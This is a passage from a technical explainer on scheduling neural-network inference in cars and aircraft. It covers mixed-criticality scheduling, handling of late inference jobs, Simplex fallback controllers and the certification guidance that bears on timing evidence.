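Giving the network the higher priority would also work here, without any mode change. The network would finish within 15 ms, and the display within 7 ms if the network kept to its lower estimate. But if the display had to finish within 6 ms, only the mode change would pass the test. Ranking tasks strictly by criticality often fails for this reason, and it did very badly on the random task sets that Baruah and colleagues generated. AMC scheduled more of those sets than any other method they compared.

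The original rule can drop work unnecessarily. If the network starts while the display is idle, it can execute for 7 ms and still finish no later than the analysis assumes, but AMC would already have changed mode after 4 ms. Bate, Burns and Davis (2022), in *Analysis-Runtime Co-design for Adaptive Mixed Criticality Scheduling*, therefore delay the mode change until a job has been unfinished for R_LO, counted from when the processor became busy with work of that job's priority or higher. The test above remains valid. In simulations of 500 task sets with periods typical of cars and aircraft, this reduced the number of low-criticality jobs that were late or never ran to 2.5% of the number under the original rule.

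### Virtual deadlines

Another approach builds on earliest deadline first, which always runs the ready job with the nearest deadline. A critical job with a distant deadline may then wait until too little time remains for its worst-case execution. The scheduler can avoid this by giving each high-criticality job an earlier, virtual deadline, so that the job starts sooner and it can detect any overrun while there is still time to react. After an overrun, the scheduler drops low-criticality work and goes back to the true deadlines.

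Each virtual deadline is the true one multiplied by a factor x between 0 and 1. If deadlines equal periods, the task set is schedulable when

U_L + U_H/x ≤ 1 and x · U_L + U_H* ≤ 1

where U_L is the share of the processor that low-criticality tasks need, and U_H and U_H* are the shares that high-criticality tasks need at their lower and higher estimates. In the example these are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.75. Any x from 0.29 to 0.83 works, which puts the network's virtual deadline between 5.7 and 16.7 ms. Ordinary earliest deadline first would have to reserve 0.3 + 0.75 = 105% of the processor.

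### Choosing the two estimates for a network

This model suits inference because the slowest inference runs can take several times as long as typical ones (4.4 times for ResNet-50 on the Jetson Orin). In the example, the ratio is 3.75, and the two tasks together normally use only half of the processor's time.

The lower estimate determines how often the system drops low-criticality work. Suppose the network runs 50 times a second and exceeds its lower estimate on 0.07% of frames, the same share that missed the deadline on the KR260. The mode then changes about every 29 seconds. The engineer can often raise the lower estimate without raising the bound. If the estimate rises from 4 ms to 7 ms, the network's normal response time is 10 ms, but the display still delays it only once, so the bound stays at 18 ms. At 8 ms, the display can delay it twice, and the bound rises to 21 ms.

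The higher execution-time estimate needs much stronger evidence than the lower one, because once the scheduler has stopped the low-criticality tasks, it has nothing left to drop. On a commercial GPU, that evidence usually comes only from measurements. Stopping other tasks frees processor time and memory bandwidth, but it may not help if a stall inside the GPU driver caused the overrun.

The hardware must also be able to interrupt low-criticality work quickly. The network in the example has 2 ms to spare, so the processor must be able to interrupt a lower-priority task within 2 ms.

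### Mode changes on AMD's Versal AI Engines

Some accelerators cannot interrupt a running task. One example is the AI Engines on AMD's Versal chips, a grid of small processors called tiles, each with its own memory. The standard tools assign programs to tiles before the system runs, and reloading part of the grid can take more than 35 ms. *Enabling Mixed-Criticality Applications for the Versal AI-Engines* (Sprave, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that loads several programs onto each tile in advance and uses one extra tile as a dispatcher to decide what runs where.

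The test used three working tiles. The high-criticality tasks were two particle filters, which estimate the car's position by comparing many guesses with laser-scanner data. Each filter had a period and deadline of 45 ms, and took up to 15 ms with 600 guesses and up to 25 ms with 1,024. The low-criticality task was a radar calculation that took 0.1 ms and repeated every 0.15 ms.

If each filter could always take 25 ms, one tile could not run both within 45 ms, so a fixed assignment has to give each filter its own tile. But two typical runs take only 30 ms. The dispatcher therefore puts both filters on tile 1 and uses tiles 2 and 3 for radar. When a filter is waiting, the dispatcher calculates the latest time at which it can start:

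latest start = arrival + deadline − worst-case time − switching overhead

If tile 1 is still busy at that moment, the dispatcher stops sending radar work to tile 2 and starts the waiting filter there. The switching overhead has to cover every delay before the filter can begin:

overhead = 2 · T_loop + T_copy + T_message + T_start + C_low

| Term | What it covers | Longest time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
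| 2 · T_loop | The dispatcher's delay in noticing that the time has come, and then that the tile is free | 0.0606 |
| T_copy | Copying the filter's input to the tile | 0.0299 |
| T_message + T_start | Sending the start signal and reacting to it | 0.0003 |
| C_low | Finishing the radar job already on the tile | 0.1 |

Sprave and colleagues round the total up to 0.2 ms, so the latest start is 45 − 25 − 0.2 = 19.8 ms after arrival. If both filters arrive together and the first takes 18 ms, the second can still run on tile 1 and finish by 43 ms. If the first takes 25 ms, the second moves to tile 2 at about 20 ms and finishes by 45 ms. As in Bate and colleagues' scheme, an overrun alone does not change the mode.

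Over nine seconds, the tiles were idle for 65.5% less time than with a fixed assignment, and every filter met its deadline. Whenever both filters kept to 15 ms, the system completed twice as many radar jobs. The researchers put the overhead at under 0.8% of the filter's worst-case time. (The rounded figure of 0.2 ms is exactly 0.8% of 25 ms.)

Only about 400 filter jobs occur in nine seconds, and the researchers assumed that 20% of them would run long. The worst-case times are the longest of 1,000 measured jobs, rounded up. These times are more trustworthy than similar figures for a GPU, because a tile's timing hardly varies and the code limits the number of guesses, but they are not computed bounds.

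The test did not include a neural network. If one ran as the low-criticality task and occupied tile 2 for 10 ms at a time, the overhead would be 10.1 ms and the latest start would be 9.9 ms after arrival. The first filter normally needs up to 15 ms, so the mode could change in almost every period. To avoid this, the designer would have to split the network into pieces that each run for at most 4.9 ms.

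Another option is to change the accelerator itself. In *MESC*, Guan, Wei and colleagues (2024) modified an open-source neural accelerator so that it can switch tasks after any instruction. On the unmodified accelerator, an urgent task could wait several hundred million cycles, or several seconds at the test system's 100 MHz, for a large network to finish. The change shortened waits by a factor of more than 250 on average and added about 5% to the accelerator's circuits and power use. Without the change, none of their task sets met all deadlines at 85% utilization.

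### Learned schedulers with a deadline check

A scheduler can also protect critical deadlines by checking each plan before running it, without waiting for an overrun. In *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems*, Blanco, Russo and colleagues (2026) use this check to make a learned scheduler safe. They trained a small neural network to assign the layers of several image networks to six simulated accelerators. Some image networks had hard deadlines, and others served requests with soft deadlines.

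Before the system starts, ordinary software builds a reference timetable in which all the hard tasks meet their deadlines at their worst-case times. The learned scheduler then proposes a new plan every 5 ms, and a fixed piece of code accepts it only if:

1. The plan respects the order of the layers and never puts two on one accelerator at once.
2. Every hard job that it completes is on time.
3. By the end of the plan, it has completed all the hard work that the reference timetable would have completed.
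4. No layer in the plan finishes too late for the layer that follows it in the reference timetable.

If any condition fails, the system follows the reference timetable for that interval and discards the soft work in the plan. Blanco and colleagues proved that the hard tasks can always finish on time from any accepted state, whatever the learned scheduler proposes next. Checking only that the total remaining work fits in the available time would not guarantee this. Two accelerators have 20 ms between them in a 10 ms window, but they can't complete three 6 ms jobs in that window, even though the jobs need only 18 ms in total.

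The learned scheduler met 99.8% of hard deadlines with the check switched off. A network that runs 20 times a second would then produce a late result about every 25 seconds. With the check on, no hard job was late, and 81.4% of soft requests met their deadlines under heavy load, compared with 59.5% for the best alternative. The proof has the considerable advantage that the hard guarantee holds however the learned part behaves. But the guarantee depends on the worst-case times in the reference timetable, and these came from profiling.

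### Objections to the model

Critics object that this research uses "criticality" differently from safety standards, whose assurance levels do not require two execution times. A braking function at the highest level needs one execution-time bound that its developers can justify. *An industrial view on the common academic understanding of mixed-criticality* compares scheduling models with the standards and notes that many researchers cite standards that are not freely available and do not always state clearly what a mixed-criticality system must do.

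The objection is right about the standards, but it matters less for the scheduling test because the braking network's guarantee uses only its higher execution-time estimate. The lower estimate supports the weaker claim that the display will also be on time in normal operation. Vestal's avionics data also show that projects already had two figures for many tasks, a measured maximum and a larger budget.

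Dropping low-criticality work is harder to defend. "Low" in these models only means lower than something else, and an ASIL B function can still injure someone if it stops. Guan and colleagues say that practical systems can't tolerate abandoning such tasks, and Bate and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about it. There are several replies:

- **Drop less.** The delayed mode change removes most of the losses in simulation, but it can't guarantee that a particular job will run.
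- **Run low-criticality work in the gaps.** Guan and colleagues let these tasks continue whenever no high-criticality task is active. At least 20% of the jobs released in high mode still finished in their hardest tests.
- **Run a cheaper version.** In Davis, Burns and Bate (2022), in *Compensating Adaptive Mixed Criticality Scheduling*, low-criticality tasks switch to simpler versions that still provide essential outputs.

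Only the last of these can give a low-criticality task a guarantee in high mode, and it requires a version of the task that is fast enough and good enough. A function that must never stop should count as high-criticality in the analysis, whatever its ASIL. If most functions are high-criticality, the method gains little because there is little left to drop.

The third objection is that AMC does not fully separate tasks of different criticality. Zhou, Samii and colleagues call "sufficient independence" the core concept of a mixed-criticality system in *Partitioned and Overhead-Aware Scheduling of Mixed-Criticality Real-Time Systems*. A fault in the display must not be able to corrupt the braking network's memory, hold a lock the network needs or take its processor time. AMC protects only the processor time, and Baruah and colleagues accept that the software that measures and limits execution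 times needs the same assurance as the most critical task. Their analysis assumes independent tasks on one processor core, so it does not address memory interference between cores.

The best evidence that engineers can combine AMC with separation comes from aviation. *Industrial Application of a Partitioning Scheduler to Support Mixed Criticality Systems* (Law, Bate and Lesage, 2019) applies AMC to aircraft engine control software, which has the highest assurance level, DAL A. The paper extends the analysis to include the scheduler's overheads and aims for the same fault isolation as fixed time windows provide. Bate and colleagues cite this work when they write that the avionics industry is adopting AMC, but Bate took part in both projects, so their assessment is not independent. An engine controller is also much easier to time than a neural network on a GPU.

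### Fixed windows, dedicated cores and hypervisors

Aviation's established method is simpler. Under ARINC 653, a standard for avionics operating systems, each application has its own partition, with separate memory and fixed time windows in a repeating schedule. An application that overruns has to stop at the end of its window, so it can't take time from the others.

Partitioning time this way leaves some of it unused. In the earlier example, the network needs windows totalling 15 ms in every 20 ms and the display needs 6 ms, so together they need 21 ms and don't fit. If the display refreshes only every 20 ms, it needs 3 ms, and the total of 18 ms fits. But the network typically uses only 4 ms of its 15 ms, and the other 11 ms stay idle because no other partition may use them.

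A hypervisor, which runs several operating systems on one chip, can permanently assign each system its own cores so that they don't share processor time. This static partitioning needs no scheduling decisions at run time, but a busy system can't use another's idle cores, and the cores still compete for the shared cache and DRAM.

| Method | Who can use a critical task's spare time? | What happens if the critical task needs its full worst-case time? |
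|---|---|---|
| Fixed windows | Nobody | It has enough time, and other partitions keep theirs |
| Dedicated cores | Nobody | It has enough time, but can still slow others through memory |
| Vestal's priorities | Any other task | Less critical tasks may be late |
| AMC | Any other task | Low-criticality tasks stop |

Open-source embedded hypervisors do not implement the mode-change schemes proposed in research. *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors* (Mignerey, Ferrari and colleagues, November 2026) covers the source code of ten schedulers in Bao, Xen, ACRN and Xvisor. None of the ten lets a developer label a virtual machine with its criticality, and none changes mode after an overrun. Developers must express criticality through partitions, time budgets or priorities, and ACRN's priority scheduler has only two levels.

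Most of the schedulers also accept settings that cannot work, such as promising three virtual machines 40% of the same core each. Only two of the ten check for this. Xen's ARINC 653 scheduler checks that its windows fit the repeating schedule. A development version of another Xen scheduler checks total utilization, but that check is not a full schedulability test.

The survey excludes commercial products such as PikeOS and QNX because their code is not public. It also covers only how hypervisors share cores between virtual machines. A real-time operating system inside one of those machines can still use AMC for its own tasks, while a fixed time window or a dedicated core separates that machine from the others. This could give a team both strict separation and a mode change, but spare time would stay within the partition.

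## Responding when inference runs late

A network on a commercial GPU will sometimes run late even with careful scheduling, because its time limit is estimated from tests. The software therefore needs a planned way to detect a late job, decide whether to let it finish, choose what to send to the actuators in the meantime, and return to normal operation.

### Detecting a late job

The program can first check for lateness before inference starts. If a network needs at most 40 ms and its result is due 50 ms after release, it must start within 10 ms of release. If the image arrives 15 ms late, only 35 ms remain, so the program can drop the image or run a faster network.

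*Analysis of Overrun Strategies in Periodic Control Tasks* (Cervin, 2005) describes three ways to handle a job that is already running. An operating system that monitors deadlines can stop the job, the code can read the clock at checkpoints, or a timer can lower the job's priority and give the next job to a fresh task. Stopping the CPU code does not cancel kernels it has already launched, so the GPU may stay busy afterward.

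According to Seidel, Maggio and Allgöwer (2026), in *A Controller Synthesis Framework for Weakly-Hard Control Systems*, common operating systems provide no way to kill late jobs, and many controllers probably check the time only when they finish. A program that hangs never reaches that check, but a watchdog can catch it. A watchdog is a separate timer that triggers the fallback if the program stops resetting it. The program should reset the timer only after producing a new result, because a reset from a background thread shows only that the thread is running.

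### Killing, skipping and queueing

The system can kill a late job, let it finish and skip the next one, or let it finish and queue the next one. In this example, a camera delivers an image every 50 ms and the network normally takes 40 ms, but the second job takes 70 ms. Each character stands for 10 ms:

```
images      1....2....3....4....5....
kill        1111.222223333.4444.5555.
skip next   1111.2222222...4444.5555.
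queue       1111.2222222333344445555.
```

The table shows how old an image can get before a newer result replaces it, if the program publishes each result immediately. The maximum age is normally 90 ms.

| Policy | One job takes 70 ms | Every job takes 70 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Kill | 140 ms | No results at all |
| Skip next | 140 ms | 170 ms |
| Queue only the newest image | 120 ms | 180 ms |
| Queue every image | 120 ms | Grows by 20 ms per image |

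Queueing is best after a single overrun. If the overload continues, a queue that keeps every image falls one second behind after 50 images.

The ranking changes if results take effect only at the start of the next period, because a job that finishes slightly late then has its result delayed by a whole period. Cervin analysed such a system, where 80% of jobs took 1 time unit and the rest took up to 2. He scored control quality by how far the process strayed from its target, with lower scores being better. A period of 2 avoided all overruns and scored 3.6. Killing late jobs achieved 3.4 with a period of 1.6, and skipping achieved 3.2 with a period of 1. Queueing never did better than 3.6. Cervin adds that killing may be preferable when a camera fixes the period.

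In *DMAC*, Pazzaglia, Mandrioli and colleagues (2019) simulated a controller that shared its processor with other tasks. Killing late jobs performed badly, because interference could delay several jobs in a row and each kill discarded the work already done. Skipping was the most robust policy, especially when the controlled process was unstable. The evidence on queueing is mixed, since Seidel and colleagues cite a 2025 experimental study that favours it.

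### Choosing an output

While a result is missing, the actuator can hold the last command or set it to zero. Vreman, Cervin and Maggio (2021), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Control Systems Subject to Bursts*, found that this choice affects control quality more than how the system handles the late job. They cite an industrial survey in which some systems had blackouts of more than ten periods. In their own test, they blocked 20 commands in a row (200 ms) to a motorized pendulum that balances upright. When the actuator held the last command, the control cost function peaked at 34 times its normal value if the system killed late jobs and 44 times if it skipped jobs instead. When the command was set to zero, the peaks were 4.0 and 3.7 times the normal value, respectively.

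If inference runs late, holding the last command keeps pushing an inverted pendulum away from upright. But in simulations of more than 130 stable industrial processes, holding the command led to faster recovery, because it continued to counteract a lasting disturbance. The engineer therefore has to choose, for each actuator, whether to hold the command or set it to zero. In a bend, for example, a steering command of zero would send the car straight on.

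Seidel and colleagues tested a similar pendulum with up to three misses in any five jobs, for two minutes at a time. They compared two ordinary controllers with controllers designed for that pattern of misses. The table shows the share of time the pendulum stayed near upright.

| Late job | Output | Ordinary controllers | Designed for misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed | Held | 23–91% | 99–100% |
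| Finished, next skipped | Held | 13–16% | 95–99% |
| Finished, next skipped | Zero | 79–98% | 96–100% |

A controller that works when the system kills late jobs can therefore fail when the system skips jobs instead. An engineer who can't redesign the controller can use the method in *Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints* (Maggio, Hamann and colleagues, 2020) to test whether it stays stable under a given number of consecutive misses, even if it was designed without misses in mind.

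### Ways to finish sooner

An early-exit network has extra output layers partway through, and an anytime network can stop at many points and still give a usable answer. *You Only Look Once at Anytime (AnytimeYOLO)* (2025) applies these ideas to object detection. To meet a deadline, the program has to choose the exit based on the time remaining, not the network's confidence. Suppose a network has three exits, which it reaches within 15, 27 and 40 ms. If it starts 20 ms late with a 50 ms deadline, it has 30 ms left and should use the 27 ms exit. The full network's published accuracy does not apply to that exit, so the team has to measure the exit's accuracy separately.

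Lowering the resolution does not always save time, because some detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, enlarge small images first. Under the resizing formula Liu and colleagues give, 1280×720 and 640×360 images both become 1344×768. Cropping can even add work, because a 500×300 crop becomes 1344×800, which is 4% more pixels than the resized full image.

Even when a lower resolution saves time, it can shorten the distance at which the car recognizes obstacles. If halving the resolution also halves the 65 m range in the earlier braking example, the highest speed from which the car can stop in time falls from 108 km/h to about 74 km/h.

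A system can also process only the important images and regions. Liu and colleagues built PP-DNN to fix the queues of old images described earlier. The system selects an image if it differs enough from the previous one, if a simple tracker has lost several objects, or if too much time has passed. It drops an image for any network that has fallen too far behind, and fills the gaps by moving the last detections along their estimated paths. Liu and colleagues ran three networks on one A10G, a server GPU, using 2,629 road images. The last column gives the share of objects that the detector found, relative to processing every image offline.

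| Configuration | Mean fusion delay (ms) | Longest (ms) | Objects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image queued | 1,989 | 2,072 | 15% |
| Old images dropped | 434 | 797 | 56% |
| Image and region selection added | 571 | 857 | 44% |
| Predicted results added (full PP-DNN) | 349 | 666 | 42% |

Dropping old images accounts for most of the improvement. Selecting regions made both delay and detection worse on these images, but slightly improved detection on a second set. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper also gives a 99th percentile of 815 ms for the original system, which can't be right if the mean is 1,989 ms. Liu and colleagues write that PP-DNN meets the hard real-time requirement of driving, but its longest delay is more than three times their example budget of 200 ms.

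Skipping images at a fixed rate is riskier. When Liu and colleagues processed only five images a second, the detector missed the most objects during sharp steering and when pedestrians were walking nearby.

A smaller backup network gives up some accuracy for speed. On ImageNet, a standard test of image labelling, ResNet-18 is right about 70% of the time and ResNet-50 about 76%, but ResNet-18 needs less than half as many multiplications. Suppose the main network takes up to 40 ms, the backup takes up to 12 ms, and the GPU needs up to 3 ms to finish kernels already running. With a 50 ms deadline, the program must switch to the backup at 50 − 12 − 3 = 35 ms, so it must sometimes abandon a main job that would have finished on time. Running the backup on a separate CPU core avoids this.

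None of these fallbacks has a WCET bound just because it is usually faster:

| Fallback | What its bound must cover |
|---|---|
| Early exit or anytime network | All layers up to the exit, including any extra output layers |
| Lower resolution | The largest image after the software has resized it |
| Critical regions | The tracker, and the greatest number and size of regions |
| Backup network | Waiting for the main network to release the hardware |

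PP-DNN's times are only measurements. A small fallback network, like the collision-avoidance networks described earlier, can have a computed time bound if it runs on a simple processor core.

### The Simplex architecture

If no network can produce an output in time, a simpler controller can take over. The Simplex architecture pairs an advanced controller, which may be a neural network, with a baseline controller and a decision module that switches between them. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that only the baseline controller and the decision module need certification in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground by switching to a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

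The switch has to happen while the baseline controller can still keep the system safe. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) divides the methods for deciding when to switch into formulas worked out in advance, proofs computed at run time, and precomputed sets of recoverable states. Formulas take little computation to check but can trigger the switch too early, while a proof computed at run time needs its own WCET bound.

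Some formulas trigger the switch away from the neural controller late. In a simulated local power grid, the formula in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) triggered it only shortly before a violation became unavoidable. Switching late gives the neural controller more freedom, but a delay in the check or the switch could use up the remaining time.

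In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace advance verification of the baseline controller with run-time checks. In one case study, neural-network controllers provably prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16s, even though they sometimes gave unsafe commands.

For late results, the latest switching time is

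latest switch = available safety time − detection − switching − fallback

In the earlier lorry example, the car has 292 ms before it must be braking fully, and the brakes need 120 ms of that. Suppose a watchdog checks every 5 ms, switching takes 2 ms and the baseline program takes at most 10 ms. Then

292 − 5 − 2 − (10 + 120) = 155 ms

A lorry could appear at any time, so the watchdog is designed for the worst case, in which one comes into range just after the last image that the network processed. It therefore starts braking when the image used for the current command is more than 155 ms old. In normal operation that age is at most 145 ms, the bound for the three-stage chain. One missed inference job adds a 50 ms period and raises the bound to 195 ms, so at this speed the car has to brake after a single miss. If the car slowed to 29.7 m/s, it could tolerate one missed job.

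### When the monitor fails

A monitor that shares hardware with the network can fail at the same moment. If both use one clock and it drops to half speed, the 155 ms limit lasts 310 ms, so the watchdog needs its own clock. Shared memory can also delay the monitor. In Bechtel and Yun's stress tests, a program ran up to 346 times slower. At that rate, a 20 µs check would take about 7 ms, longer than the 5 ms allowed for detection. A monitor on a separate small processor with its own memory avoids both problems.

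False alarms can be dangerous too, since braking hard on a clear motorway risks a rear-end collision. If a single late frame were enough to trigger the fallback, a network that runs 20 times a second and is late on 0.07% of frames, the share measured on the KR260, would trigger it about 50 times an hour. Raising the age limit would reduce the false alarms but leave less time to brake.

Switching back too soon can make the system alternate between controllers, which can be unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. In the original Simplex design, once the baseline controller takes over, it stays in charge permanently, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) instead sets a minimum wait, called a dwell time, so that the system can settle before the advanced controller returns.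 A single on-time result isn't enough to show that the system has recovered. After ten missed deadlines, some of the industrial processes that Vreman and colleagues simulated needed about 20 on-time cycles to return to normal, and others needed more.

The hardest failure to notice is an old result that looks new. PP-DNN's predictor publishes object positions at the camera's full frame rate, so a watchdog that only counts messages might not trigger if the detector stopped. Each result should carry the capture time of the last image that a network processed, and the program that commands the actuators should check that time itself. A frozen camera driver can attach new times to the same image, so the sensor also needs to number each image.

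## Presenting timing evidence to a certification authority

A manufacturer often has to convince someone outside the project that its product will meet its timing deadlines. An aircraft maker needs approval from an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), while a carmaker usually has an independent assessor check its safety work. Both need a timing argument, which starts from a claim about the whole vehicle and supports it with smaller claims that can be checked by testing or calculation.

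The table outlines such an argument for the camera-based braking function in the lorry example, where the car travels at 30 m/s and the software has 172 ms to react. Here the network's 40 ms response time consists of 28 ms of execution, 8 ms of interference and 4 ms of waiting for other tasks (invented figures).

| Step | Claim | Evidence | Defect to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | The car can stop in time if the software reacts within 172 ms | Detection range, braking tests, brake delay | The braking figures come only from dry roads |
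| Execution time | The network takes at most 28 ms alone | Static analysis, or tests plus a justified margin | The team timed a different build or discarded slow first runs |
| Interference | Other programs add at most 8 ms | List of channels, stress tests, memory budgets | The stressors were mild, or the cameras were off |
| Schedulability | The network finishes within 40 ms and the chain within 145 ms | Response-time analysis | The analysis assumes that urgent work can interrupt the GPU at any moment |
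| Monitoring | The car brakes if the image in use is more than 155 ms old | Tests that deliberately delay or stop the network | The watchdog shares a clock with the network |
| Configuration | Every car runs the build that the team tested | File checksums, driver version, clock settings | An update recompiles the network without new timing tests |

An error in one step carries over into later ones. If interference could add 18 ms instead of 8, the network would need its whole 50 ms period and the chain's bound would rise to 155 ms. That is still within the 172 ms budget, but any further delay would trigger the watchdog. An assessor can test the argument by picking one number, such as the 28 ms, and tracing it back to the raw measurements to see which build, board and clock speed produced it. If the number comes from tests, the applicant should call it an estimate in the claim and state the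 test conditions.

Monitoring can't replace the other steps. A watchdog can trigger a safe stop when a result is late, but it doesn't show that late results are rare. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of certification methods for machine learning in which run-time monitoring, formal verification and architectural constraints each met only some of the objectives.

### Multicore guidance in aviation

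Aviation's main guidance on interference between cores is in EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) and the FAA's advisory circular AC 20-193, *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024). Neither is mandatory, so a company can propose another way to comply. In Europe, the alternative must provide an equivalent level of safety and be approved by EASA.

Both documents apply to chips with at least two active cores if any program on the chip, or the hardware itself, has assurance level A, B or C. They do not apply if everything is level D or E. The table lists the FAA's main objectives for timing.

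| Objective | What the company has to show | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Resource Usage 1 | It has recorded the chip settings, such as clock speeds and cache allocation, that let the software meet its timing requirements | A, B, C |
| Resource Usage 3 | It has identified the interference channels and verified its remedies | A, B, usually C |
| Resource Usage 4 | Total demand does not exceed what the chip and its interconnect can supply | A, B |
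| Software 1 | Every program works correctly and has enough time while all the software and hardware is running | A, B, C |
| Error Handling 1 | It can detect failures inside the chip and contain their effects | A, B |

At level C, a company can skip the interference analysis if its safety assessment doesn't require robust partitioning, but it must then test all the programs running together.

Robust partitioning has two parts. Resource partitioning prevents a program from corrupting another's memory or using more than its share of the hardware. Time partitioning ensures that no program needs more than its allotted execution time, whether the other cores are idle or busy. A company that has verified both can test each program and determine its WCET separately, with the other cores idle. Without robust partitioning, the company can do this only for programs whose interference it has shown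 to be under control. For all other programs, the FAA expects the company to determine the WCET by analysis and confirm it with tests on the actual chip while all the software is running.

If six programs share a chip and a supplier updates one of them, robust partitioning keeps the timing evidence for the other five valid. Without it, the company may have to repeat the WCET tests for all six. But robust time partitioning is hard to demonstrate on an ordinary chip. Cache partitioning alone would not be enough, since a program on the Raspberry Pi 3 still ran more than 300 times slower with the cache partitioned.

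The company also has to show that its list of interference channels is complete. Khelassi and colleagues modelled the Raspberry Pi 4 with PHYLOG, a method designed to help applicants certify multicore processors. Engineers use small test programs to check the model's predictions of which memory requests interfere, and they have to correct the model if a test contradicts it. An assessor can trace the evidence from the chip's manual to the measurements, but the evidence is weak wherever the manual is vague, as it was about the Raspberry Pi 4's GPU.

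Neither document covers operating systems that move tasks between cores at run time, or simultaneous multithreading, where one core runs several threads at once. EASA adds that its objectives still apply in these cases. Linux moves tasks between cores by default, so a team that uses it would have to fix each task to a core or justify the movement. Both documents also require the company to identify features that change clock speeds to save energy, because these changes can affect timing. The Orin Nano's GPU clock, for example, dropped to about half its maximum when both partitions were busy.

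### Whether the guidance covers GPUs and neural accelerators

Both documents define a core as a device that executes software, which could include a GPU. However, they make an exception for cores that communicate only over conventional data buses and share no memory, cache or interconnect, and they include in this category "graphics processors, each under the control of another core".

This exemption probably does not cover a GPU that shares DRAM with the CPU, as on a Jetson, because the sentence describes a category that rules out shared memory. A company might read the sentence more broadly, as exempting every GPU that takes its work from a CPU, but the stricter reading better fits the purpose of the guidance, since GPU traffic made CPU tasks on the DGX Spark take up to 2.5 times as long.

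Even if the GPU itself is exempt, the company must still account for its memory traffic. It has to ensure that software and "hardware components" together don't demand more than the chip can supply, and both documents define a hardware component as any part that can access shared resources independently. This definition covers GPUs, neural accelerators and camera interfaces that write directly to memory. A stress test that loads the CPU cores but leaves the GPU idle would therefore be incomplete.

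Neither document mentions neural accelerators by name or explains how to determine the WCET of a GPU kernel. A company that wants to use a neural accelerator or a GPU should agree with the authority on how to interpret the documents during planning, before it commits to a chip.

### DO-178C and ISO 26262

DO-178C requires developers of level A to C avionics software, on any processor, to consider worst-case execution time when they verify the source code. The final summary for the authority must state the timing margins and how the developers measured them. The standard does not prescribe static analysis or any other method.

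DO-178C also requires tests to exercise the program's code, but code coverage is weak evidence for a neural network. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that a single test case can achieve 100% coverage, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. That one test leaves nearly all possible cache and memory states untried, so full coverage is no evidence that the tests included the slowest run.

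ISO 26262, the car standard, requires developers to estimate an upper limit on their software's execution time. If functions with different ASILs share a chip, developers must also show freedom from interference, which means a failure in one function can't cause another to violate a safety requirement. Otherwise, they must develop all the software to the highest ASIL present. The standard's examples of timing faults include blocked execution, deadlock and wrongly allocated execution time.

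Freedom from interference is a weaker condition than robust time partitioning. If a display program slows the braking network from 28 to 36 ms and the network still meets its deadline, the display has not violated a safety requirement. The developers can also detect a fault instead of preventing it, for example with a watchdog that stops the car. Detection alone isn't enough for a function that has to keep working, such as steering at speed.

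ISO 26262 has no equivalent of the aviation objectives for interference channels, although its part on semiconductors gives some guidance on multicore chips. A car project can still use the aviation objectives as a checklist.

### Standards for machine learning in December 2026

The newer documents deal mainly with training data, model errors and human oversight, and leave most timing questions to the older standards.

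| Document | Status | Relevance to timing |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800, for AI in road vehicles | Published December 2024 | Extends the safety process to AI components; developers still need ISO 26262 for execution time and interference |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, for AI in safety functions generally | Published January 2024, with ISO/IEC TS 22440 planned as its successor | Sorts AI uses by how well existing safety standards apply; sets no requirements of its own |
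| EASA's concept paper on AI | Issue 02 in use; comments on proposed Issue 03 closed in August 2026 | Specifies which evidence to renew after a change of hardware |
| EASA's proposed AI rules | Not final | General framework first, rules for each area of aviation later |
| ED-324/ARP6983, for machine learning in aeronautical systems | Draft | Covers verification on the target hardware |

As a technical report, TR 5469 contains only guidance, so a supplier can't meaningfully claim that a product's timing "complies" with it. TS 22440 is meant to turn that guidance into requirements, and a team should check its publication status before citing it in a safety plan.

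ED-324 is the most relevant of these documents for a neural network on an aircraft. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), the standard has two main phases, the first for designing and validating the network and the second for implementing and verifying it on the target hardware. It relies heavily on DO-178C and its hardware counterpart DO-254, so the existing guidance will probably still cover WCET and interference. EASA is expected to accept ED-324 as a way to comply with its future rules.

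EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. An August 2025 presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target publication date of June 2026, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026. The supporting information and example applications are due in June 2027.

EASA's rules will take longer. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the comment period on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Meanwhile, EASA (2026) has extended its concept paper to cover reinforcement learning and systems that can operate without a person present.

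Issue 02 of the concept paper is already useful for configuration control. If a company moves an approved network to different hardware, EASA lets it reuse most of its evidence about data and training, but all eleven implementation objectives apply again. They also apply again after a change of development environment, such as a new version of the training framework. This rule makes sense for timing because three TensorRT builds of the same network differed in speed by up to 58%.

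### What approvals and certificates cover

In 2026, Aït-Aïssa and colleagues of ONERA, Airbus and the University of Toulouse wrote that aviation is "not yet ready to embed dedicated accelerators". They describe an industry still moving from single-core to multicore processors, in which safety-critical systems rarely use more than four cores at once because of certification costs. This account is based on their knowledge of the industry rather than a survey.

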